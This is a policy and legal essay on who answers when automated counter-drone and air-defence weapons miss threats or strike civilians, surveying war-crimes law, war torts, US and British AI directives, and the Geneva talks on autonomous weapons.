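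Proving a breach is harder. The law forbids attacks on civilians, but it excuses an honest and reasonable mistake, as the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2022) explains in *The Case for War Torts*. Attackers must also take feasible precautions, though the US military's law-of-war manual maintains that poor judgement leading to civilian deaths does not by itself violate that duty. The pilot's country would therefore have to argue about whether the operator could have phoned the duty officer in the 30 seconds before the shot and, if there was no time, whether the commander should have organised the watch differently. A score of 72 does not show that the mistake was reasonable unless someone knows how often objects with that score turn out to be harmless.

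Even a successful claim might bring the pilot's family nothing, because the money would go to the pilot's country, which need not pass it on. Crootof notes that states regularly waive such claims in peace treaties. A family that sued the United States directly would face state immunity.

If the gun had shot down an American aircraft by mistake, there would normally be no foreign state to complain and no war crime to prosecute. The main remedy would be discipline, though Central Command found that no disciplinary action was warranted after the Patriot shot down an American F/A-18.

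### An honest mistake is not a war crime

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. Customary international law sometimes accepts recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, points out that an honest mistake of fact rules out all three, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. A soldier who sincerely mistakes a Red Cross ambulance for an enemy tank and fires at it has not committed a war crime.

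The operator who believed the classifier is in the same position. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, sees the same gap whether an algorithm carries out the attack or a person relies on an algorithm, so requiring human approval does not close it. A prosecutor would face different problems with each person:

| Person | Conduct | Mental state | Causation |
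|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in the loop | Approved the shot | Thought the microlight was a hostile drone | Clear |
| Operator on the loop | Did nothing, which may not count as an attack | May not have noticed the alert | Depends on whether there was time to stop the gun |
| Commander who chose the setting | Gave an order months earlier | Meant to defend the base | The operator could have intervened |
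| Contractor's engineer | Wrote the software | May have known that it confuses microlights with drones | Several people made later decisions |

A post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes an even simpler case, in which a vehicle's automatic defence system malfunctions and fires into a crowd of civilians. An officer who switched on a reliable system to stop rockets did not intend to hit a crowd, though at first sight the officer seems clearly responsible. The causal link may be easier to prove than with a human subordinate, since the weapon fired because the officer had activated it, but causation does not establish intent.

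The operator loses this defence if the duty officer phones to say that the object is a civilian microlight and the operator approves the shot anyway. The classifier's label would then be irrelevant, because the operator knew the label was wrong.

Heller suggests that someone involved earlier may know what the person firing does not. In his example, an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones. The officer who activated it did not know this could happen, but the programmer knew from testing the software. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. But the officer committed no crime, so it is unclear whose crime the programmer would have aided. Knowing that software sometimes makes a mistake is also very different from knowing that it will kill these particular people.

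Someone can break the law of armed conflict without committing a war crime. In 2015, an American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed 42 people. The US military found that some of its personnel had violated the law of armed conflict, but it did not regard the attack as a war crime because they had not known the building was a hospital. It took administrative or disciplinary action against 16 people.

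### A machine is not a subordinate

Command responsibility cannot easily fill the gap. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally liable when:

1. forces under the commander's effective command and control commit a crime within the court's jurisdiction;
2. the commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to;
3. the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or refer it for prosecution; and
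4. the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

Article 28's "should have known" standard makes a commander liable for negligence only if a subordinate has committed a crime. An operator who made an honest mistake has not committed one, so the commander is not liable under that standard, even after ignoring complaints about the classifier.

Heller reports that nearly all scholars think the gun itself cannot be the subordinate. A subordinate can understand an order, intend a crime and face punishment for it. A commander who switches the gun off or changes its threshold is controlling equipment. In an earlier article, *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Crootof considers treating such a system either as a weapon or as a soldier who has gone rogue. Under either comparison, nobody is directly liable for a crime unless a person acted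 wilfully.

Mako writes that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies, but later recommends it for commanders who deploy a system with foreseeable and serious defects. The recommendation is sensible as policy, but it would require changing Article 28 or reading it very generously. As the article stands, such a commander would have to be personally guilty, for instance by using the gun knowing that it would kill civilians.

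If a person did commit a crime with the gun, the number of people involved would not necessarily prevent their commander's conviction. Heller cites an appeal judgment in the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, which held that prosecutors need not name the subordinate who committed the crime if they can show that the culprit belonged to a unit under the commander's control. Article 28 also covers civilian superiors, such as a contractor's managers, but only if they knew of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it.

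### Heller and Bo on accountability gaps

Heller accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill civilians without anyone being criminally liable. He denies that this is a reason to ban them, because human soldiers also make lethal mistakes that no court can punish. He thinks the important question is whether the machines would make such mistakes more often than soldiers do.

Marta Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that this is the wrong comparison because armed forces mostly combine people and machines, and errors arise from how they interact. She cites the concept of a "forced error", in which a person makes the final mistake but earlier faults in the system made it inevitable. She also argues that the existing gap is not natural, and that it persists partly because the law concentrates on intended harm and officials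 lack the will to pursue anything else. As more people and software contribute to a strike, each person finds it easier to believe that someone else was at fault.

Bo expects prosecutors to shift their focus from deliberate attacks to failures of supervision, and from intent to foreseeable risks, though by her account no court had yet tried anyone for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting. She also worries that courts will place too much responsibility on the nearest operator, as has happened after some aircraft and car accidents.

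Her main example is Lavender, software Israel has used to help select people to attack in Gaza. A source told +972 Magazine that officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was male. If so, human approval contributed very little. The Israeli military has said its systems are only tools to help analysts.

In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) concedes that lawyers must examine mixed teams and calls automation bias a reasonable fear. But he adds that people also reject good advice, in which case the human is the problem. He wants people in the loop only when the weapon can't be trusted. He thinks a state should have to show that its weapon would obey the law at least as well as soldiers would in the particular setting, and he expects weapons to meet that standard in the air and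 at sea long before they do in crowded cities.

The experiment with West Point cadets supports some of both arguments, since the cadets followed some wrong advice but rejected much more correct advice. Heller is right that a death no one can be punished for is no worse because software contributed to it, and a gun that killed fewer civilians would be better even if some deaths went unpunished. But his test requires separate error rates for people and machines, and Bo doubts that anyone has good ones for people. Heller points to psychological experiments and to records of how accurately soldiers shoot, but those records show whether soldiers hit what they aimed at, which helps little when an operator approves the wrong target. The Patriot's record is also hard to use, because the British Tornado was lost after a computer misclassified it and a lieutenant approved the shot, so the error belongs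 wholly to neither.

Bo's case for reform is stronger than her case against comparison. A state could compare the whole team with the gun acting alone, or with soldiers who have no classifier, but it would still have to decide who answers for the errors that remain. Heller's test does not help with that decision.

### Enough law, too little evidence?

The United States and some other governments consider the existing law sufficient if states design and review their weapons properly. On this view, the main difficulty is the practical one of finding out who did what. Heller is fairly optimistic that investigators can do this, because orders and programming usually leave a trace in the machine. An operator who keeps using a gun after it has fired at a microlight would also find it hard to plead ignorance.

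At the base, a useful log would record the score, the threshold, the video the operator could see, the time available and who last changed the settings. It could expose a lie about what the operator knew, but it might also prove that everyone made an honest mistake, and so that nobody was criminally liable. The log helps the pilot's family only if they can see it, and Mako warns that classified software and training data may make that nearly impossible, as the state secrets privilege did for the Stark families.

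### Making states pay for accidents

In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) proposes that states compensate civilians harmed by their acts in armed conflict, whether or not the acts were lawful and without anyone having to be found guilty of a crime. Her 2016 proposal covered only serious violations of humanitarian law. Under the 2022 proposal, the microlight pilot's family could receive money even if the operator, the commander and the contractor had all behaved reasonably.

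Criminal courts are poorly suited to compensating victims, because they seldom award compensation to individuals and the people they convict rarely have enough money to pay it. When the ICC ordered reparations from Ahmad al-Mahdi, its trust fund for victims, which relies largely on voluntary contributions, had to cover the cost. Crootof suggests an international tribunal, a claims commission that works more like an insurer, or a mixture that lets victims choose between a quick payment and a full hearing. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) discusses the choices still to be made about causation, defences and the standard of liability.

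She also argues that having to pay would encourage states to learn from accidents. If wrongful engagements by an automated gun cost more, the base would have a reason to raise the alarm threshold or buy a better classifier. Raising the threshold would let more hostile drones through, and the soldiers who bore that risk would still be unable to sue. That might be fair, since the townspeople never agreed to live beside the gun, but making states pay for only one kind of error will affect the other. It is also unclear whether a state would owe anything for failing to stop an enemy drone that hit the town, since the more obvious defendant would be the state that sent it.

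States would have to agree to all this, and those that fight most would expect to pay most. For now, the two nights at the base compare as follows:

| | The drone that got through | The microlight shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Who may face punishment | Service members who neglected a duty; commanders may also lose their posts | The same people for neglect; for a war crime, only someone with the required intent or knowledge |
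| Whom victims may pursue | A contractor, but not the Army if the victims are soldiers | The United States, through the pilot's country; possibly a contractor |
| What the accuser must prove | For discipline, a known duty and its neglect; for a suit, a contractor's fault that the government did not dictate | For discipline or a suit, much the same; for state responsibility, an unlawful act by the state; for a war crime, a guilty mind as well as the act |
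| Likeliest obstacle | Nobody clearly held the duty, or the evidence is secret | The operator honestly believed the machine |

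## What do governments now require of the people who supervise weapons?

Most of the law on missed threats and wrongful attacks applies after somebody has been hurt. Governments also write policies in advance on how their forces may build and use automated weapons. For the people at the invented base, such a policy should establish who must decide to fire, who may stop the gun and who is accountable afterwards. It also matters whether the policy covers the radar and the classifier or only the gun.

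### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main public American policy is still the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense did not define "appropriate", and the directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop". As Tan notes in Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates.

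A ship under missile attack needs a different rule from a base with 30 seconds to look at a blob. But the directive's vague wording also lets commanders exercise their judgment months before a shot, by choosing where to put a gun, when to switch it on and what it may fire at. The gun at the base could therefore satisfy the directive with the operator on the loop, even if nobody looked at the object it destroyed.

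The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon to use "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. It does not divide this duty among these people, so the operator and the duty officer could not use it to work out which of them should check the list of expected flights.

The rules for operators' screens are more specific. Designers must make clear which actions the operator needs to take and which the system will take, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A Patriot display that met the first requirement might have warned the tactical director in 2003 that readying the launchers would let them fire by themselves. But the directive was already in force in December 2024, when the crew of USS Gettysburg relied on displays that were less accurate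 than they assumed. A written requirement may do little for a ship whose combat system is decades older.

The military services must also certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgment, and must review that training periodically. Operators and commanders are supposed to understand a system's limits in realistic conditions, including how an enemy might fool it. The Patriot crews of 2003 had little training of this kind.

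An operator-supervised weapon must let its operators end an engagement before the weapon does unacceptable damage. Any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must stop or prompt the operator for more input. These requirements apply to the equipment and do not give the duty officer override authority.

### Who reviews the gun before anyone uses it?

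Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless the directive exempts it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first approval, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole process for urgent military need.

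The base's gun is exempt from this review but still needs the ordinary safety and legal reviews. The Pentagon is trying to speed these up through its September 2026 counter-drone memo, described in *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon release reposted by the St Kitts Nevis Observer. Under the memo, lawyers should generally finish a review within ten days of receiving the necessary information. The services will not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

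Avoiding duplicate paperwork makes sense, but reviewers will have to decide what counts as a material change. A classifier that worked well in a desert may raise many more false alarms beside a town with crop-spraying drones and a police air unit, even though nobody has altered the software.

The directive relies on the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI to address who answers afterwards. Under those principles, personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI, which could describe any of the people at the base. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability risks.

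### The siren and the gun

The directive applies only to weapon systems, including software that points out targets for a gun, so it covers the base's classifier. If the contractor sold the same classifier to a base with no gun, where it only sounded a siren, the directive probably would not apply, even though a miss could kill just as many people.

Even for weapons, the directive deals mainly with firing at the wrong thing. It defines an "unintended engagement" but has no equivalent term for a missed threat. It covers missed threats only indirectly, by requiring that a weapon work as expected against an enemy trying to defeat it and by noting that reducing failures doesn't mean never engaging targets. It gives commanders no guidance on how many missed drones are acceptable.

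Tan points out that it is also unclear how the directive would classify planning software, meaning AI agents that gather information and propose courses of action to commanders. For AI in general, a 2021 Pentagon memo sets out six tenets that call for oversight, testing and continuous monitoring, among other things. In October 2026, GAO published a survey of ten officials from different AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

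Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the rules themselves are clearly weak. Alissa Czyz, GAO's director for the review, said the tenets were "a memo" and "not a department instruction". The office that helps to teach them was allowed to hire ten people and had filled three posts by February.

### An update that has not appeared

In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI in national security. The deadline passed in September. The Pentagon had not released a new version by late that month, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), and no announcement is known to have followed by early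 December, so it is unclear what the update changes, if anything. Officials may have finished it without publishing it, as they did with new targeting doctrine in April.

The memorandum describes the update only in general terms. The new directive must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. Trump did not tell the Pentagon whether to keep or drop the standard of appropriate human judgment. AI systems must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system with an operator on the loop could meet that definition as easily as one with an operator in the loop.

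The memorandum sets much firmer limits on companies. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Four months earlier, the Pentagon had fallen out with the AI company Anthropic, which insisted that its technology was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

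A military can reasonably refuse to let a supplier switch off its defences during a war. If the contractor then discovers that its classifier mistakes microlights for drones at every base that uses it, the contractor can only warn the government. An official with the power to act quickly has to receive that warning. The Army's project office knew about the Patriot's clock error two weeks before the Dhahran attack but never told crews how often to restart the system.

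The memorandum's "Accountability" section makes commanders and heads of agencies answerable for protecting privacy, free speech and other civil liberties, but doesn't mention wrongful engagements. The memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so the microlight pilot's family could not base a claim on it.

### When AI takes the first step

The targeting doctrine of April 2026 goes further than the directive in describing what may come. It foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor it, and warns that faster wars and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", as quoted in Bloomberg's article on NDTV. The warning is in a chapter on the future of targeting and does not authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also cautions against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It says AI-assisted decisions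 raise serious moral and legal dilemmas and need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide those guidelines.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This may be true of newer AI tools, but it is harder to apply to automated weapons in general, since a Patriot in automatic mode can launch without anyone approving the individual target. The official also promised a human in the loop only for "critical operational decisions", which means someone must judge which decisions are critical.

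The doctrine is clearer than the directive about who is responsible. Commanders answer for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, and for following the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever automated tool they use. The doctrine covers targeting as a whole, including programs that only recommend targets. This is role responsibility, not criminal liability, and the doctrine doesn't specify what the operator should check before approving a shot.

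### What Congress is considering

Congress has so far concentrated on oversight and organisation. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which is already law, concerns notification when the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements. It also adds provisions on legal reviews to an earlier law on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons. Notification would let lawmakers ask why an urgent case justified skipping the senior review, but the waiver doesn't require their consent.

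A proposal for the following year's defence act would create a military command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* notes that only the Senate Armed Services Committee's version includes it. Hegseth has told the department to prepare a similar command by October 2027. A memo published on 3 December set milestones for that command, including choosing a leader for the president to nominate by early January. But Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about support in Congress.

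Hawley's history of the Patriot shows that it can be very hard to find out who tested a weapon and who decided that its crews were ready. A single command could make this easier, but it would not settle who must approve a shot.

### Named officers in Britain

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout defence, so it would cover a classifier that sounds an alarm as well as one that controls a gun. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee its projects' compliance with the ministry's ethical principles. One principle requires that humans be clearly responsible for what a system does and have defined means of controlling it throughout its life.

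| Policy | Who must decide | Who may stop the system | Who answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Commanders and operators, using "appropriate" judgment | Operators, if the weapon is operator-supervised | Personnel in general | Weapons and the software that finds their targets |
| US targeting doctrine (2026) | People today, with AI perhaps taking the first step later | People who monitor, with unclear powers | Commanders | Targeting, including decision aids |
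| NSPM-11 (2026) | Left to the updated directive | The government, never a supplier alone | Commanders and agency heads, for civil liberties | AI for national security |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Left to each project | Left to each project | Senior officers, for following the principles | AI throughout defence |

Naming an officer gives an investigator somebody to ask why a project went ahead. That would have been useful after the Patriot shootdowns, when the accounts did not make clear who had approved the flawed rules. But the named officer may never have visited the control room, and cannot be expected to know that on a particular night the operator thought the duty officer was checking the flight list. British policy on the decision to fire leaves about as much room for argument as the American phrase does. The ministry rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate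 human involvement".

### What China and Russia accept

China says it favours banning some autonomous weapons, but its definition is narrow. In a 2022 working paper for the talks in Geneva, it described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and can learn to exceed what people expect of it. If a weapon must have all of these features to be banned, adding an off switch would exempt it. The base's gun would then be acceptable even if the operator had far too little time to use the switch.

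Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own form of human control. In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. These positions concern international rules, so we can learn little from them about what a Russian or Chinese operator must do day to day.

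### What the experts agreed in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023, its members asked a group of government experts to draw up, by consensus, elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft at each session. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that support for negotiating based on this draft grew from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

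Reaching consensus was difficult. On 4 September 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported doubts that the countries meeting that day would agree on anything. They did agree, but The Washington Post later reported that the United States and Russia had first forced the removal of several safeguards. According to Fakti.bg's summary of that report, the closed sessions took about 15 hours, and each of the two delegations had roughly ten lawyers.

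One of the deleted provisions would have required a person to check certain AI-identified targets before a strike. Another would have required autonomous weapons to behave predictably and reliably. Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, a Cypriot report that draws on Human Rights Watch's account of the talks, adds that the final text no longer mentions explaining or tracing what a weapon did, or how states should design and develop one. Negotiators also narrowed the text's scope from international law as a whole to humanitarian law.

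The text still recognises that complying with humanitarian law requires human judgment and control, and it limits weapons that nobody can use in accordance with that law. The deletions matter more for the base, because a duty to check targets would have applied directly to the operator's work, and a duty to make a system's behaviour traceable would have helped an investigator find out why the classifier gave a microlight a score of 72.

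### Two more years of talks

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for its seventh review conference, to decide what to do with the text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

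Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference's members agreed on a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The experts will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

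The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result. In a statement reported by Anews, it pointed out that 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument in a General Assembly committee the month before. Far fewer were ready to negotiate on the experts' text, partly because supporting negotiations on some instrument is easier than accepting a particular draft.

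### Would a treaty change anything at the base?

Supporters of a treaty worry most about weapons whose users don't know exactly what they will hit, or when and where. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the Red Cross argues that this uncertainty makes it hard to follow the rules that protect civilians, since somebody has to judge whether an attack would cause disproportionate harm. The argument is strongest for a weapon that searches a wide area for hours, and weaker for a mast-mounted gun that can reach only the sky around one base. The gun's operator still needs to know whether a civilian is flying there.

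The Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, would also ban any that people cannot meaningfully control. The UN's human rights office warns that armed groups and criminals may find it easier to obtain weapons that target people if those weapons are not banned. Human Rights Watch criticised November's agreement for not setting out the steps needed to adopt new rules while the technology advances.

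The United States and others reply that humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, which the treaty's supporters do not dispute. The United States also argues that AI can make attacks more precise and reduce harm to civilians, and that America's rivals use autonomous weapons with less oversight. A treaty that Russia refused to join would restrain only its members. This is a serious practical objection, but an odd one for the United States to rely on after helping Russia weaken the text.

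Existing law also doesn't specify how long an operator must look at a target or how many bases one person may watch. New rules could, but the text that survived in September mostly doesn't. Making that text binding would add little, because states already may not use weapons in ways that humanitarian law forbids. Restoring the duty to check targets would probably matter more to the operator. Even then, the 20 seconds that Israeli officers reportedly spent on each target suggested by Lavender might count as a check, unless the rule also required enough time and independent information.

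A stricter treaty would probably leave the base's gun legal, with some limits, because it fires at drones. It would do even less about missed threats, since the talks concern weapons that attack. The delegations in Geneva were not negotiating about who can send people to the bunkers, but the watch team at Tower 22 needed someone on the night shift with clear authority to do that.

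## How can roles and override authority be written down without gaps?

A base commander can decide and write down who may stop the gun or send people to the bunkers without a treaty. Research on highly automated cars offers a principle to start from: nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority.

### Ability, authority and responsibility

Ability includes the skill, time, tools and staff that a task needs. Authority is what a person or machine is allowed to do, which may include changing who does a task. At the invented base, the operator has authority to approve or stop a shot, but only the base commander can move the operator from in the loop to on the loop.

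By this principle, if one operator watches four bases, the commander should either give that operator fewer screens or stop holding them responsible for all four.

The duty officer is still in a double bind, with a duty but no override authority. David Woods and Richard Cook, who study human error, have also described this mismatch. The officer must either stay within the role and perhaps lose the base, or exceed it and break a rule. The problem may go unnoticed for years. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues discuss in *Behind Human Error* why such "latent failures" can exist without causing accidents.

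Designers sometimes break the principle on purpose. In one experimental car, the automation could take over in emergencies that developed too fast for a person to react, but the driver could still override it, as the law required. This may be a reasonable compromise, as long as nobody counts the driver's override as a safeguard in such emergencies.

The principle limits what the operator can fairly answer for but leaves the rest unassigned. If the operator missed an alert because of the four screens, somebody still has to answer for that setup.

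### Control that leads back to a person

Campaigners and diplomats often demand "meaningful human control" over weapons without defining it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turn the phrase into two conditions that a designer can check. They don't consider it enough to have a person in the loop.

The condition they call tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. They borrow a test from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose the commander wants the gun to hold fire whenever a civilian is flying nearby. The system would have to register a civilian who was there and hold fire, and it would also have to register when no civilian was there. It must do both across a realistic range of situations, and a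 good record so far doesn't prove that it would.

For example, one image classifier was good at telling wolves from huskies, but it relied on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The classifier at the base might have learned that anything flying after midnight is hostile, and it would seem accurate until the police began flying night patrols.

The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may fairly hold them to account for it. Suppose the contractor's engineer knows that microlights often score above 60 but thinks that firing decisions are the Army's business, while the commander accepts responsibility for the gun but has never seen the figures. Neither meets both requirements, so a chart could assign every duty to a named person and still fail this condition.

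*What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, a British training aid for defence projects from Principles into Practice, compares the problem to looking after a neighbour's dog. The sitter is accountable for what the dog does, but the neighbour shares that accountability if they never mentioned that it dislikes postmen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly expect users to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers to make that check practical. The commander should therefore ask for error rates on local aircraft before switching the gun on, and the contract should require the contractor to supply them.

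Tracking and tracing are better for finding faults than for certifying that a system is safe. Somebody still has to decide how reliable the system must be and whose reasons count. A system can also meet both conditions while a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack. But the base can use the tracking condition to find an easy improvement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that separate lanes could keep automated cars away from cyclists they can't handle. Similarly, the base could agree on a corridor for police drones and block the gun from firing into it, without improving the classifier.

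### Orders that armed forces already use

Armed forces have several standard ways to divide decisions about firing, and each of them settles only part of the problem.

| Device | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Crews may fire at anything not identified as friendly | Who checks for friendly aircraft |
| Weapons tight | Crews may fire only at targets identified as hostile | Whether a computer's label counts as identification |
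| Weapons hold | Crews may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order | When an approaching object justifies self-defence |
| Management by consent | The system waits for approval | What the person must check first |
| Management by exception | The system proceeds unless a person stops it | Whether the person has time to stop it |
| Command by negation | A subordinate acts and keeps a superior informed, and the superior can cancel | Whether the superior is paying attention |
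| Commanding officer's standing responsibility | One person answers for the whole unit | Who does each task |

Weapons free, tight and hold determine what a crew may do when they are unsure what an object is. Consent (in the loop) and exception (on the loop) determine what happens when the crew do not respond. A commander has to set both. If an unidentified police drone approaches the base, the operator may shoot it down under weapons free but not under weapons tight. If the gun is in automatic mode under weapons tight, the classifier's label may become the only identification anyone makes, so the order would offer much less protection than it seems to.

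Management by exception saves only the time a person would have spent deciding. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student presentation at MIT, gives rough times for a Patriot engagement: 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify the target, and 20 seconds to choose a launcher and load the missile's data. Removing the crew's check would therefore save a minute at most. Some Iraqi missiles flew for only three or four minutes, so a minute could matter, but a commander should know how much time the automatic mode saves before giving up the check.

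The US Navy uses command by negation so that subordinates can act without waiting for permission. It works when the superior hears about an action early enough to cancel it. Under Navy regulations, a captain's responsibility for the ship is absolute unless a competent authority relieves them, and delegating a task doesn't remove that responsibility. A sleeping captain can't stop a missile, but has the authority to train the watch, write its standing orders and decide when it must wake the captain, and can fairly answer for doing those things badly. The rule can therefore fit the principle that responsibility should not exceed authority and ability. Because of the rule, investigators had someone to question after the attack on USS Stark, but it had not ensured that anyone was at the close-in gun's controls.

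### A machine that may overrule the pilot

Sometimes the machine has the greater ability. The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system prompts the pilot when a crash seems likely. According to the U.S. Air Force, if the pilot does nothing, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, starts a 5-G climb and then gives control back.

The system must satisfy three requirements, which Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists in order of priority:

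1. Do no harm, for instance by exceeding the limits of the aircraft or the pilot.
2. Do not interfere with low flying, combat manoeuvres or close formation.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Preventing collisions comes last because a system that kept taking control during ordinary low flying would itself be dangerous, and pilots might switch it off. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks preventing a nuisance warning above recovering the aircraft.

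Pilots insisted on having final authority over their aircraft, so the team testing the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) at first let them override it at any time. NLR, a Dutch aerospace research centre, attributes the change in that attitude to extensive testing and discussions with F-22 test pilots. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports the system's fourth confirmed save since it entered service in late 2014. Final authority would have been useless to that pilot, who was unconscious. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in 2026, according to *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (U.S. Air Force, 2026).

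Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, argue more generally that whether a person must have final authority depends on the context. The F-16 is an unusually easy case, because almost nobody wants to hit the ground and an unnecessary climb usually does little harm. If a gun fired whenever its operator seemed slow, nobody could reverse the decision. A closer equivalent at the base would be a machine with authority to *stop* a shot, for example when an aircraft sends a valid friendly reply. Even that carries a risk, since an enemy who copied the reply could fly straight in.

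### Who answers while a car drives itself?

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets rules for a person who sits in the driver's seat while a machine drives. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably its maker or software developer, with general responsibility for keeping the car up to that standard. The entity must be reputable, financially sound and competent, and its name goes on a public register. If a car can travel with nobody in charge, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems during the journey.

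The person in the seat, called the user-in-charge, is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. They still answer for their own fitness to drive and for setting off in a car that was obviously dangerous. The driver's criminal liability doesn't automatically pass to the company, but the government can suspend or withdraw the company's authorisation if the car breaks a traffic law.

When the car needs the person to take over, it issues a "transition demand". The government must set requirements designed to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

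1. anyone who may legally be in charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities;
2. the person has enough time to prepare and take control;
3. the car keeps driving safely and legally during that time;
4. the car gives another signal when the time is up; and
5. the car copes safely if the person still hasn't taken over.

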